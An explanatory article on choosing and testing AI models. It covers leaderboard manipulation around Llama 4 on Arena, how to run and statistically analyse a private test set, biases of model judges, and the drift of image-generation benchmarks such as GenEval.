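In April 2025, Meta announced its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score of 1417. The announcement, which Willison quotes, credited the score to "an experimental chat version". The downloadable model was different, and it came 32nd when Arena ranked it, according to The Decoder (2025). heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. But the entry didn't state that the scored model differed from the downloadable one.

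Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Arena before launching Llama 4. The study examined 2 million votes on 243 models and found that Arena let some vendors test many versions and publish only the score they liked best. Keeping only the best score inflates the result through luck, as it does with repeated benchmark runs.

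Singh and colleagues demonstrated the effect by entering two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

The researchers and Arena disagree about how much a vendor can gain by testing several versions of a model. In the paper's simulations, the gain is about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage but only about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the simulated gain depended on a spread the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said fresh votes would shrink it to zero. It also argued that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error.

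Arena's figure seems to be about what luck alone would produce. Gemini 4 Carbon had a margin of ±10 points after 4,262 votes, which implies a standard error of about 5. If a vendor tested 27 identical models with that error, the best score would be about 10 points too high on average. Those 10 points add little more than one percentage point to the win rate. But 10 points also separated third place from seventh in November's text ranking, so a lucky score could give a vendor a much better rank to advertise.

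Fresh votes remove only the part of a rating that came from luck. If the versions really differ, a vendor can release the one that voters like most, and its rating will stay high. Arena thinks this helps vendors find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that vendors will tune models to suit Arena's voters and serve other users less well. When they trained a small model on data that was 70% Arena conversations, its win rate on a test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on MMLU, the academic test, fell slightly. Arena objected that a model had judged the answers, so the experiment didn't measure human votes.

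Both sides have interests here. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, a vendor whose models Arena ranks, and Arena works with vendors to test their unreleased models.

Arena later tightened its rules. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of any model it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy as of April, now requires a vendor that wants an early score to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. This rule is meant to prevent a repeat of what happened with Llama 4. However, vendors can still test several versions in private, and Arena shares those results only with them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and set a public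 limit on the number of versions.

### Does it matter if a model is pleasant to use?

In November 2026, many people on Twitter praised Gemini 4 Neon and criticised GPT-6.2 Astra, although Astra ranks above Neon on SemiAnalysis' GDPx benchmark. Kan and colleagues, who run GDPx, argue that such opinions mostly reflect how pleasant a model is to work with. They think most influencers don't give the models problems hard enough to show which is more capable. They agree that OpenAI's new models are very unpleasant to use, and compare Astra to a brilliant colleague whom everyone puts up with. They have a benchmark to promote, but their explanation would explain why Astra did better on the benchmark than on Twitter.

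A model that follows instructions, answers quickly and is easy to talk to is arguably more useful, because an agent that ignores a request or needs three corrections takes up a person's time even if it eventually succeeds. Arena's agent ranking measures some of this, using signals such as retries, signs of disapproval and "steerability", or how well the model follows the user's direction. In the November ranking, Neon came third with 18.3% and GPT-6.2 Astra seventh with 13.9%, so Neon's popularity wasn't limited to influencers or to chat.

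Obedience is hard to measure, though. Until September, Arena based its steerability score only on whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model earned nothing if it got everything right and had more chances to score if it made more mistakes. Arena now judges every turn that it can.

Which side is right depends on how hard the work is. Suppose Maple is a capable model that is awkward to use and takes ten minutes of a person's time per task, while Willow is weaker but pleasant to use and takes four. A person has to redo any task that either model fails.

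| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, Maple / Willow | 95% / 92% | 40% / 15% |
| Time to redo a failed task | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Average human time per task, Maple | 11.5 minutes | 190 minutes |
| Average human time per task, Willow | 6.4 minutes | 259 minutes |

Willow saves time on easy tasks and Maple on hard ones, so online opinion could be a good guide for someone who writes emails but a poor one for someone who designs chips. The example also depends on people noticing every failure. If they miss some, a pleasant manner can do harm by making a wrong answer more convincing.

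### What a quick trial can settle

An afternoon of testing can reveal that a model can't read a company's files, refuses ordinary legal questions or takes too long to answer. If a fault affects 30% of requests, ten tries have a 97% chance of revealing it. A few days of normal use can also show whether the model fits the way a team works, which benchmarks can't measure.

A small difference in quality is much harder to see. In a trial of ten tasks each, a model that succeeds at 70% of tasks will do at least as well as one that succeeds at 80% about 40% of the time. Rare errors are even harder to see. Ten successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. It takes about 300 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one request in a hundred, and a firm that summarises 10,000 leases a year would run into that fault about 100 times.

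## Building and running a private test set

A private test set consists of unpublished tasks from the buyer's own work, which two models attempt under the same conditions. If the set is large enough, it can detect small differences between the models that an afternoon's trial can't.

### Preparing and running the test

The buyer should first write down what decision the test has to settle and which mistakes would rule a model out. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes testing a filter to remove false alarms from the company's secret scanner, which looks for passwords and keys left in code. Hiding a real leak does more harm than raising a false alarm, so the team decided in advance how far recall (the share of real secrets that still trigger an alert) could fall. It then looked for the version that removed the most false alarms within that limit, and cut them by 95% on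 its test data. The law firm from the earlier examples might decide to switch to a cheaper model if its pass rate is at most 3 points lower than the current model's and it gets no more dates wrong.

The tasks should come from real work. According to Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems*, the company stopped testing its shop assistant on hand-picked examples and now samples merchants' actual conversations. But a random sample may contain hardly any rare cases, and mistakes on those can do the most harm. Airbnb therefore samples in proportion to traffic, then adds extra tasks from less common regions, unusual types of input and past incidents, according to Saberidokht's *From weeks to a day*.

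The extra tasks need a separate score, or a weight that matches their share of the work. Suppose the firm tests 160 ordinary leases and 40 with handwritten changes, but leases with handwritten changes make up only 2% of its work. A model that passes 80% of the ordinary leases and 50% of the others has a raw score of 74%, but it would pass 79.4% of the firm's normal workload.

Graders should agree on the pass standard before they see any test outputs, or they may adjust it to suit what a favourite model does well. The firm could require the right parties, rent and dates, and fail any summary that gets one of these wrong. Two lawyers can check whether the standard is clear by separately applying it to a few old summaries from outside the test set.

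The buyer should then give both models the same instructions, tools and time limits, and choose the effort setting instead of leaving it at the default. GitHub changed one thing at a time, testing a new prompt and a new model separately before combining them. The software should also record what each attempt costs and how long it takes. Uber does this in its code review test, which uses real code changes with known bugs, sorted by difficulty. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that open-weight models cost Uber at most $0.30 per review, while frontier models cost $0.50 to $2.50.

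Someone who isn't grading the outputs should first remove the models' names and shuffle the order. Graders may still recognise a model by its style. If they're comparing two models and can correctly guess which one wrote each output much more than half the time, the test isn't really blind.

It also helps to compare the old model with itself, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. Two sets of outputs from the same model should get similar scores. A large difference usually means something is wrong with the harness or grading, although chance alone will produce a "significant" difference about one time in 20.

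The last step is to read the failures. GitHub's team sorted its failures by whether the model, the prompt, the input, the surrounding software, the dataset or the label was at fault. If a lease summary leaves out the rent because the scan is missing a page, a better model won't help. Reading some of the passes is useful too, since the grading may be too lenient.

### Grading by code, by people or by another model

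Comparing two models on 200 leases produces 400 summaries to grade. The table is based on a person who needs five minutes per summary and earns the average American wage of $33.54 an hour. For each summary, the model judge, GPT-6 Sol, reads a 10,000-token lease and a 1,000-token summary and generates 500 tokens.

| Grader | Cost of 400 grades | Most useful for | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
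| Code | almost nothing, once someone has written the checks | dates, sums, software tests | passes bad work that meets the checks; fails good work in an unexpected format |
| People | about $1,100 | judgement, usefulness, tone | slow; graders disagree and get tired |
| Model judge | about $11 | long texts with a clear rubric | favours some outputs for reasons other than quality |

A lawyer who charges $300 an hour would cost $10,000 instead of $1,100, so the firm has a strong reason to automate some of the grading.

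Grading answers with code works well only when the code can check what matters. Dropbox tried automatically scoring answers by how closely their wording or meaning matched a reference text. Its *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* reports that some answers scored high even though they cited no source or invented file names.

Human graders also disagree, and the buyer should measure how much. Shopify has at least three product experts grade each conversation and treats their agreement as the most a model judge can achieve. One of its measures is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if graders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Two graders who each pass 70% of outputs would agree 58% of the time by chance. If they agree 84% of the time, kappa is (84 − 58) / (100 − 58), or 0.62. Shopify's experts reached 0.69 with each other. Its model judges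 started at 0.02 and reached 0.61 after the company repeatedly revised their prompts.

You can also combine the three methods. Code can check dates and sums, and a model judge can grade the rest. GitHub treats the judge's verdict as a prediction and sends uncertain, disputed and high-impact cases to people, along with a sample of the apparently clear ones.

### Biases of model judges

Model judges tend to favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the answers shuffled and the models' names removed. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave the same answer.

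All eight models favoured their own work, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The bias was about the same when the judges had no rubric. Hiding the models' names didn't reduce it either. On the same questions, it averaged 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. A safer choice is a judge from a vendor whose models aren't in the comparison.

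*BiasScope* (2026) describes judges that score identical text differently when they see a famous model's name. Hiding names is therefore still sensible, but it doesn't stop a judge from preferring a familiar style.

Longer answers also did better in the medical study, where doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places. Some of that gain may be deserved, because a longer answer can be more complete. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, measures the preference for length more cleanly by looking at pairs of answers that people called a tie. When the judge didn't call a tie, it picked the longer answer 69% of the time. The judges also favoured the answer they saw first. On overall quality, they gave the same verdict in both orders only 70% of the time. Several of these judges were small or old models, so the best current ones may do better.

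A buyer can avoid the order effect by having the judge grade each output separately. If the judge has to compare pairs, the buyer can run each pair in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdicts conflict.

Verdicts also change by chance. Saberidokht reports that the same judge's scores moved by about 1% between runs on the same data, while the real improvements Airbnb was looking for were only 1% to 3%. Airbnb now stores each verdict and reuses it whenever a model produces an identical output. This makes the results repeatable, but it also preserves any wrong verdicts.

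### Checking a judge against people

The judge's errors affect a comparison in a predictable way. If θ is the true pass rate, the judge will report:

reported pass rate = θ × (share of good work it passes) + (1 − θ) × (share of bad work it passes)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's error rates from a sample that people have also graded. With those rates, you can solve the equation for θ. The next table shows why the rates have to be measured for each model.

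| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 70% | 75% |
| Reported, if the judge passes 90% of good work and 20% of bad work from both | 69% | 72.5% |
| Reported, if it passes only 80% of the new model's good work | 69% | 65% |

If the judge has the same error rates on both models, the gain shrinks from 5 points to 3.5. If the judge is harsher on the new model, perhaps because that model's summaries are shorter, the better model appears worse.

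Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal with real data. Fiedler measures a judge by the share of good work it passes minus the share of bad work it passes, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from one small model and 0.09 on answers from another. When Fiedler corrected both models' results using error rates from just one of them, a comparison put the worse model ahead with high confidence.

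A judge can agree closely with people and still have this problem. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which a judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced false differences about 37% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%. Kappa measures how many errors the judge makes, not which model they favour, and even a few errors can make a comparison wrong if they all favour the same model.

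Arawjo recommends that people grade the outputs for at least 30 randomly chosen tasks, covering every model on each task. Nobody should use those tasks to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge would then look more accurate than it is. In its simplest form, the correction is:

corrected gain = judge's gain on all tasks + (people's gain − judge's gain on the tasks both graded)

Suppose the judge finds the new model 4 points worse over 200 tasks. On 50 of those tasks, lawyers find it 6 points better and the judge finds it 3 points worse, a gap of 9 points. Adding that gap to the judge's overall score of −4 gives a corrected gain of 5 points.

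The judge doesn't make those 50 human grades as good as 200. If people grade m of n tasks and ρ is the correlation between their grades and the judge's, the combined data are worth about this many human grades:

m / (1 − ρ² × (1 − m/n))

When ρ² is 0.6, 50 human grades and 200 judge grades together are about as informative as 91 human grades alone. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge if ρ² is below 0.2.

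### A worked example with 200 tasks

Suppose the law firm has graded one summary of each of 200 leases from each model, and all the grades are reliable:

| | New model passes | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| Old model fails | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The new model passes 75% and the old one 70%, a gain of 5 points. To find the margin of error, the firm can use the paired method in Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Each lease gets a difference D of +1 if only the new model passes, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if both pass or both fail. The average of D is (30 − 20) / 200, or 0.05.

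The variance of D is the average of D² minus the square of the average. D² is 1 for the 50 leases on which the models differ and 0 for the rest, so the variance is:

50/200 − 0.05² = 0.2475

Dividing by the number of tasks and taking the square root gives the standard error:

√(0.2475 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 points

The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gain, which gives −2 to 12 points.

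If the models had summarised different leases, the firm would have had to add the two separate variances:

√((0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 200) = 0.045, or 4.5 points

The paired error is smaller because an easy lease helps both models and a hard one hurts both, so much of the luck in choosing leases cancels out.

The interval includes zero, so the 200 tasks are too few to show that the new model is better. But the firm had decided to switch if the cheaper model was at most 3 points worse, and the whole interval is above −3, so a larger loss is unlikely. The firm still has to check the dates separately.

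To plan a test that can detect a gain, the firm needs this formula:

tasks needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / gain²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of the chosen size. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 7.85 × 0.2475 / 0.05², or about 780 tasks. With 200 tasks, the chance of detecting it is only about 30%. The next table assumes that the models differ on a quarter of the tasks, as they do here.

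| True gain | Tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 2,170 |
| 5 points | 780 |
| 10 points | 190 |
| 20 points | 40 |

The gain in this formula should be the smallest one that would change the decision, chosen before the test. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against using the observed gain afterwards to argue that a ranking is true or false. The buyer also has to estimate the variance before running the test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that for many tests the variance is close to p × (1 − p), where p is one model's pass rate. The old model's 70% pass rate gives 0.21, so the firm would have planned for about 660 tasks.

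Comparing more models increases the risk of finding a false winner. Five models make ten pairs, and ten independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false difference. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) therefore recommends adjusting for the number of comparisons as well as pairing the questions. A simple, cautious adjustment is to divide the 5% level by the number of pairs.

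### Related tasks and repeated runs

The calculation assumes that the 200 leases are independent. If they came from 40 landlords who each used one template for five leases, a model that misread a template might fail all five. In the extreme case, where D is always the same for a landlord's five leases, the firm effectively has 40 tasks, and the standard error rises from 3.5 points to 7.9.

Miller calculates the standard error by group. For each landlord, the firm subtracts the average D across all leases from each lease's D, adds up the results and squares the total. It then adds the squares for all landlords, takes the square root and divides by the number of leases. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping made the standard error of a model's score three times as large. A firm with related tasks gains more from adding landlords than from adding leases from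 the same landlords.

Running each task several times reduces the part of the error that comes from a model's inconsistency. If a model passes a lease in three of five runs, its score for that lease is 0.6, and D becomes a difference between two such averages. The five runs must not count as five tasks, because they say nothing about how the model would do on other leases. With K runs per task, the variance is:

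variance between tasks + variance between runs / K

Wang found that when two models are tested on the same questions, variation between runs usually accounts for most of the noise in the comparison. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the scores of a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 points to be significantly different, or by 8 points if the results were compared question by question. Averaging over many runs as well reduced this to between 2 and 4 points.

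Suppose two-thirds of the law firm's variance comes from differences between runs. Five runs per lease would reduce the standard error from 3.5 to 2.4 points, and the firm would need about 360 leases instead of 780 to detect a 5-point gain. But it would have to pay for 1,800 runs of each model instead of 780. Adding new tasks is therefore better than repeating runs, unless new tasks are hard to find or grade.

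Some testers lower a model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its outputs are, to get more consistent results. Miller advises against this, since it can change the model's average score and make its scores vary more between tasks. The test should use the temperature the buyer will use at work.

### What 30 tasks can show

A small team may have only 30 suitable tasks. If the models differ on a quarter of them, the standard error is about 9 points, and the true gain has to be about 23 points for an 80% chance of detecting it. A test of this size can identify a clearly unsuitable model or a very large improvement.

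Suppose the new model alone passes eight tasks and the old one alone passes one. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time, so the new model is probably better. The size of the gain is still very uncertain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Position* that the usual formulas make intervals too narrow for small tests. Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one to each of the two counts and two to the number of tasks before applying the paired formula. Here, it puts the gain between 3 and 41 percentage points.

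Choosing between many options with so few tasks is riskier. Arawjo tested eight prompts for sorting support tickets and repeatedly drew 20 of the 120 tickets at random. The prompt that scored highest on those 20 was an inferior choice 43% of the time.

Thirty tasks are more useful for finding types of error. A fault that affects 10% of tasks has a 96% chance of appearing at least once. The team can then collect more tasks of that type and test them separately.

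### Two company trials

Microsoft's *Not all model upgrades are upgrades* (July 2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its successor, Sonnet 5, whose token prices are a third lower. The test set has 12 software architecture tasks and three upgrades of existing projects. Each model attempted every task five times in GitHub Copilot, for 150 runs in all, and an AI model graded the results.

| | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
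|---|---|---|
| Architecture: attempted the right task | 75% | 75% |
| Architecture: followed established conventions | 90% | 78% |
| Architecture: average cost per run | $0.54 | $0.47 |
| Upgrades: attempted the right task | 60% | 100% |
| Upgrades: correct configuration | 0% | 0% |
| Upgrades: average cost per run | $0.55 | $2.01 |

Sonnet 5 was slightly cheaper for architecture tasks but cost 3.7 times as much for upgrades, where it used ten times as many tokens. Its token use was also erratic. On one architecture task, it used 16,000 tokens in one run and 6.6 million in another.

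Most of Sonnet 5's 40-point gain in the upgrade results depends on one project, which shows why related runs matter. Sonnet 4.6 failed six of its 15 runs, and five of those failures came from that project, where it kept installing version 1.22.1 of a toolkit instead of the requested 1.22.0. Neither model got the configuration right, so Sonnet 5 didn't finish the upgrades despite scoring 100%. Microsoft ran each model at its default reasoning effort, so differences between those defaults may explain part of the difference in cost.

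Microsoft's *Your work might not need the smartest model* (2026) followed in September with tests of Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra on three upgrade tasks. On an upgrade of the programming language Java, Astra scored 93% and Sonnet 76%. After Microsoft gave both models a written guide to the task, Astra stayed at 93% and Sonnet rose to 97%. With the guide, Sonnet cost $12.71 per run and Astra $67.33. The guide changed which model scored higher, so a private test should include any guidance the models will have at work. With only five runs per model on each task, Sonnet's 4-point lead could be chance, but the difference in cost is hard to attribute to chance.

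Unblocked, which sells tools that give coding agents background knowledge about a company, tested models on its customers' real work. *What We Learned Moving Our Agent Loops from Anthropic to GLM* describes how two models reviewed the same code change with the same prompt. Customers saw both sets of comments without knowing which model had written them, and their reactions counted as votes. Over several thousand reviews, Claude Opus had the smallest share of negative reactions. The open-weight GLM 5.2 came close, and a GPT-based model was far behind.

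Unblocked trusts only this ranking, because few comments get a reaction and people react more readily to bad ones. Reactions also can't reveal bugs that a model missed. But the test did measure whether developers would find the comments a nuisance, which the company cared about.

Based on token prices, GLM should have cost 95% less than Claude. When each model reviewed the same change once, GLM cost 68% less, because it made more tool calls and more mistakes. One review by each model is weak evidence, but the company's later records are stronger. As GLM's share of code review calls rose from 6% to 86%, the cost per call fell from $0.089 to $0.027, while the cost of a service that stayed on Claude hardly changed.

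### What goes wrong

Prompts written for the old model can put the new one at a disadvantage. Unblocked found that step-by-step instructions written for Claude were counterproductive on models with built-in reasoning. It had also been sending GLM an effort setting it thought meant "minimal", but GLM treated every value except "high" as maximum effort. For a fair test, the buyer can start with the existing prompt to see what would happen if they switched today, then adapt the prompt to the new model on practice tasks and run both models on tasks that nobody has used for tuning. An answer key based on the old model's approved outputs creates a similar bias because it rewards the new model for copying the old one.

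A private test set can leak through normal use because the vendor receives every task the buyer sends to its API. The buyer should check whether the contract lets the vendor keep the tasks or train on them. If a model grades the answers, that model's vendor also receives the grading standard and any reference answers. To help detect contamination, the buyer can keep some equally hard tasks unused until a major decision. If a new model then scores clearly higher on the used tasks than on the unused ones, the used tasks may have been in its training data.

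Tasks also go out of date as the work changes, and they can become too easy for new models. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* gives an example from the software company Qodo, whose coding tests showed no improvement in Claude Opus 4.5 even though the model had become much better at longer tasks. Buyers can keep the set relevant by replacing part of it every few months. If they leave the rest unchanged, they can compare new results with old ones, as long as they also run the old model on the new tasks.

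Choosing the measure after seeing the results can make a chance difference look real. If a buyer compares two equally good models on five independent measures, such as accuracy, tone and speed, there is a 23% chance that at least one shows a statistically significant difference. Someone who wants to switch can then base their case on that measure. Stopping the test as soon as the result looks good also raises the risk of a false difference, from 5% to about 14% if the buyer checks at five evenly spaced points. The buyer can prevent both problems by writing down the main measure and the number of tasks before the first run.

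## Testing image models

A private test set also works for image models, but the grading and the cost calculation are different. Thousands of different pictures could satisfy "a poster for our spring sale", whereas a question about the rent in a lease has one correct answer. Picture quality has at least five parts: whether the picture contains what the prompt asked for, whether its text is legible and correct, whether it looks real, whether an edit leaves the rest of the picture alone, and whether a product or character looks the same in every image.

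### Prices and rankings in late 2026

Some vendors charge a flat price per image. Others charge for image tokens, the units in which a model reads and produces pictures. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* lists prices of $5 per million tokens for text input, $8 for image input and $30 for image output, so a picture that costs 21 cents takes about 7,000 output tokens. The number of tokens depends mainly on the picture's size and the quality setting, so the bill is easier to predict than a reasoning model's. Edits cost extra because the customer pays for the picture going in as well as the new one coming out. Two rounds of corrections mean paying to generate three pictures.

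The quality setting can affect the price as much as the choice of model. *GPT Image 2 low vs medium vs high* (Joe, 2026) gives prices of 0.6, 5.3 and 21.1 cents per image for the three settings of one OpenAI model, a 35-fold range. The newer GPT-Image-2.6 models also have a complexity setting, which controls how much the model plans before it draws. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide says this setting has no separate fee. It defaults to high, which the guide says can introduce unwanted changes, so a buyer who mostly needs small edits should also test low complexity.

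The ratings and prices below come from Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which ranks models by blind votes. They date from shortly before OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November. The last column applies the usual rating formula to each model's rating gap with the leader.

| Model | Rating | Price per 1,000 images | Votes the leader would win |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, max quality (OpenAI) | 1195 ± 9 | $211 | – |
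| GPT Image 2, high quality (OpenAI) | 1171 ± 9 | $211 | 53% |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 (SpaceXAI) | 1153 ± 11 | $60 | 56% |
| MAI-Image-2.6 (Microsoft) | 1148 ± 10 | $39 | 57% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 1124 ± 8 | $67 | 60% |
| Muse Image (Meta) | 1112 ± 10 | $10 | 62% |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 1100 ± 8 | $134 | 63% |
| FLUX.2 [dev] (open weights) | 1000 | $12 | 75% |

Sunburst costs 21 times as much as Muse Image and would win 62 of 100 votes against it. Google's two models are poor value on this measure, since Microsoft's is cheaper than either and has a higher rating. The OpenAI ratings apply only to the expensive quality settings, so a buyer can't use them to judge how good a 0.6-cent picture would look.

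Ratings from different dates aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis gave GPT Image 2 a rating of 1339 earlier in 2026 and 1171 later. The order changed too. HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 was level with GPT Image 1.5 in the earlier ranking but 85 points behind it in the later one. A change of voters may be the reason. According to Artificial Analysis' *Image Model Comparisons*, the ratings now combine votes from a recruited panel with public votes cast before 1 January 2026. HiDream's model came out in June, so public votes on it no longer count.

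A model's rank also depends on the task. Nano Banana 2 is 24 points ahead of Nano Banana Pro at making new pictures, but *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* reports that it was 17 points behind on an earlier ranking for edits. A high rank also doesn't last long. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena* (2026) announced third place in May. In Artificial Analysis' later votes, the model was fourth among those already on sale in May, two points behind the third, which roughly supports the claim. But by then newer models had pushed it down to tenth overall.

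### Cost per usable image

People who work with image models usually generate several images and keep the best, so the price per image understates what they pay for each one they keep. Like the cost per success, the cost of a usable image is the price of generating an image plus the cost of reviewing it, divided by the share of images kept.

The next table compares two hypothetical models. It assumes that someone earning the average American wage spends ten seconds looking at each picture, which costs about 9 cents.

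| | Cheaper model | Dearer model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per image | $0.04 | $0.12 |
| Share of images kept | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| Cost per usable image, before the time spent choosing | $0.20 | $0.15 |
| Cost per usable image, including that time | $0.67 | $0.27 |

The more expensive model already costs less per usable image, and counting people's time makes the difference much larger. Counting that time also favors the more expensive model when comparing models on sale. If nobody looked at the pictures, Sunburst would have to produce usable ones 21 times as often as Muse Image to justify its price. If a designer spends ten seconds looking at each picture, three times as often is enough. That ratio would be even lower if the designer earned more or looked for longer.

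### How software scores a picture

Vendors and researchers usually report automatic scores, because it is slow and expensive to pay people to look at thousands of pictures and check each one against its prompt, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows".

One common method uses an object detector, a model trained to find and label things in photographs. It draws a box around each object, and a program counts the boxes labelled "bicycle". Another model classifies the colour inside each box. The program checks positions by comparing the boxes' coordinates, which works for "left of" and "above" but not for "in front of". It can also reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the two boxes overlap too much.

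A second method is to ask questions about the picture. A language model writes a question for each part of the prompt, such as "Are there four bicycles?" and "Are the cows plastic?", and a model that can read images answers each one. The score is the share of answers that match the expected ones. Our prompt has seven parts (two numbers, two objects, two descriptions and a position), so a picture whose only mistake is a fifth bicycle scores six out of seven.

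Similarity scores give one number for the whole picture. CLIPScore converts the prompt and the picture into lists of numbers and measures how close the lists are, but *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) notes that it doesn't correlate strongly with human judgement. A newer score, VQAScore, is the probability that an image-reading model gives to "Yes" when asked whether the picture shows the whole prompt.

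Model judges still make mistakes when counting or measuring. Hu and colleagues had their judge first mark the evidence on the picture, for example by drawing a box around every die or extending the line of a compass needle. A simple program then did the counting or geometry. On 117 difficult questions, the judge's answers matched people's 68.4% of the time without the marks and 91.5% with them.

### How GenEval drifted

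GenEval, a benchmark from 2023, has 553 short prompts about objects, colours, numbers and positions, and uses an object detector to score the pictures that models generate. Developers have cited GenEval scores as evidence of progress in many launches and papers, often for gains of two or three points. When the benchmark came out, its scores matched human judgments on 83% of pictures.

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, checked whether that was still true. They collected 23,226 human judgements of pictures by eight models, with three people judging each picture. The table shows six of the models.

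| Model | GenEval's score | People's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

The detector had not improved along with the models. Its training photographs usually showed dining tables from above, surrounded by chairs or people. When Bagel, a 2025 model, drew a table differently, the detector labeled it a bench.

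This fault lowered some models' scores much more than others', whereas wrong answer keys in text benchmarks mostly lower every model's score by the same amount. Gemini scored six points below Qwen-Image on GenEval, but people rated the two almost equally. A buyer who relied on the automatic scores would have wrongly concluded that Qwen-Image was clearly better.

The fault also hid how easy the test had become. When a language model first added detail to the prompts, as many image products do, human raters gave Gemini a score of 96.7%. *EPIC* (2026), a later paper that introduces a method for making pictures follow their prompts, had GPT-5.5 re-examine 227 pictures that GenEval had marked wrong. GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them (84%) met the prompt.

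GenEval 2 has 800 harder prompts, with 100 at each level from three parts to ten. Half of its 40 kinds of object come from outside the photo collection used to train GenEval's detector, and it adds numbers up to seven and relations such as "behind" and "chasing". In the human grading, the best model got 85.3% of the parts right but only 35.8% of the whole pictures. If each part had an independent 85.3% chance of being right, 62% of three-part pictures and 20% of ten-part pictures would be entirely right. The leading models did worse than this estimate on the longest prompts, getting hardly any pictures entirely right. A buyer with detailed briefs should therefore ask what share of whole pictures were right.

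Kamath and colleagues also changed the scoring. Their method, Soft-TIFA, uses one question about each part and records the judge's confidence in the right answer. The whole picture's score is the geometric mean of these values, which a single low value pulls down sharply. If the judge gives 0.95 to six parts and 0.10 to the seventh, the ordinary average is 0.83 and the geometric mean is 0.69.

If you pick one correct and one incorrect picture at random, Soft-TIFA gives the correct one a higher score 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore. But the scores aren't success rates. Gemini averaged 44.6, but people found only 31.0% of its pictures fully correct. Soft-TIFA also seems to stay accurate for longer. VQAScore became less accurate on image models released after the judge it used, while Soft-TIFA's accuracy fell less. Kamath and colleagues warn that its accuracy could still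 drift over a longer period.

### What blind votes reward

*Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, calls vote rankings the de facto gold standard for comparing image models overall. These rankings avoid the detector problem because people judge the pictures. However, a voter comparing two pictures notices striking light and rich texture at once, but has to count to find out that one has 22 dice instead of 23. The survey adds that the mix of prompts can bias a ranking and hide systematic weaknesses.

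*GenOlympiad* is a useful check because its 801 prompts have requirements that a grader can verify, such as 23 dice that add up to 131. Nano Banana Pro did best among the image models, meeting every requirement on 23.9% of the tasks scored. GPT Image 2.5 did so on 14.9%, but a model judge gave its pictures the highest marks for beauty. GPT Image 2.5 also leads Nano Banana Pro by 95 points in Artificial Analysis' votes, as you would expect if voters rewarded polish more than accuracy.

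This is only one pair of models, though, and Hu and colleagues found a strong correlation between votes and their scores overall. The test may also be harder on OpenAI's models, because they hand-wrote example prompts that each exposed a typical failure of GPT-Image-2, and a language model wrote the rest using these as a guide.

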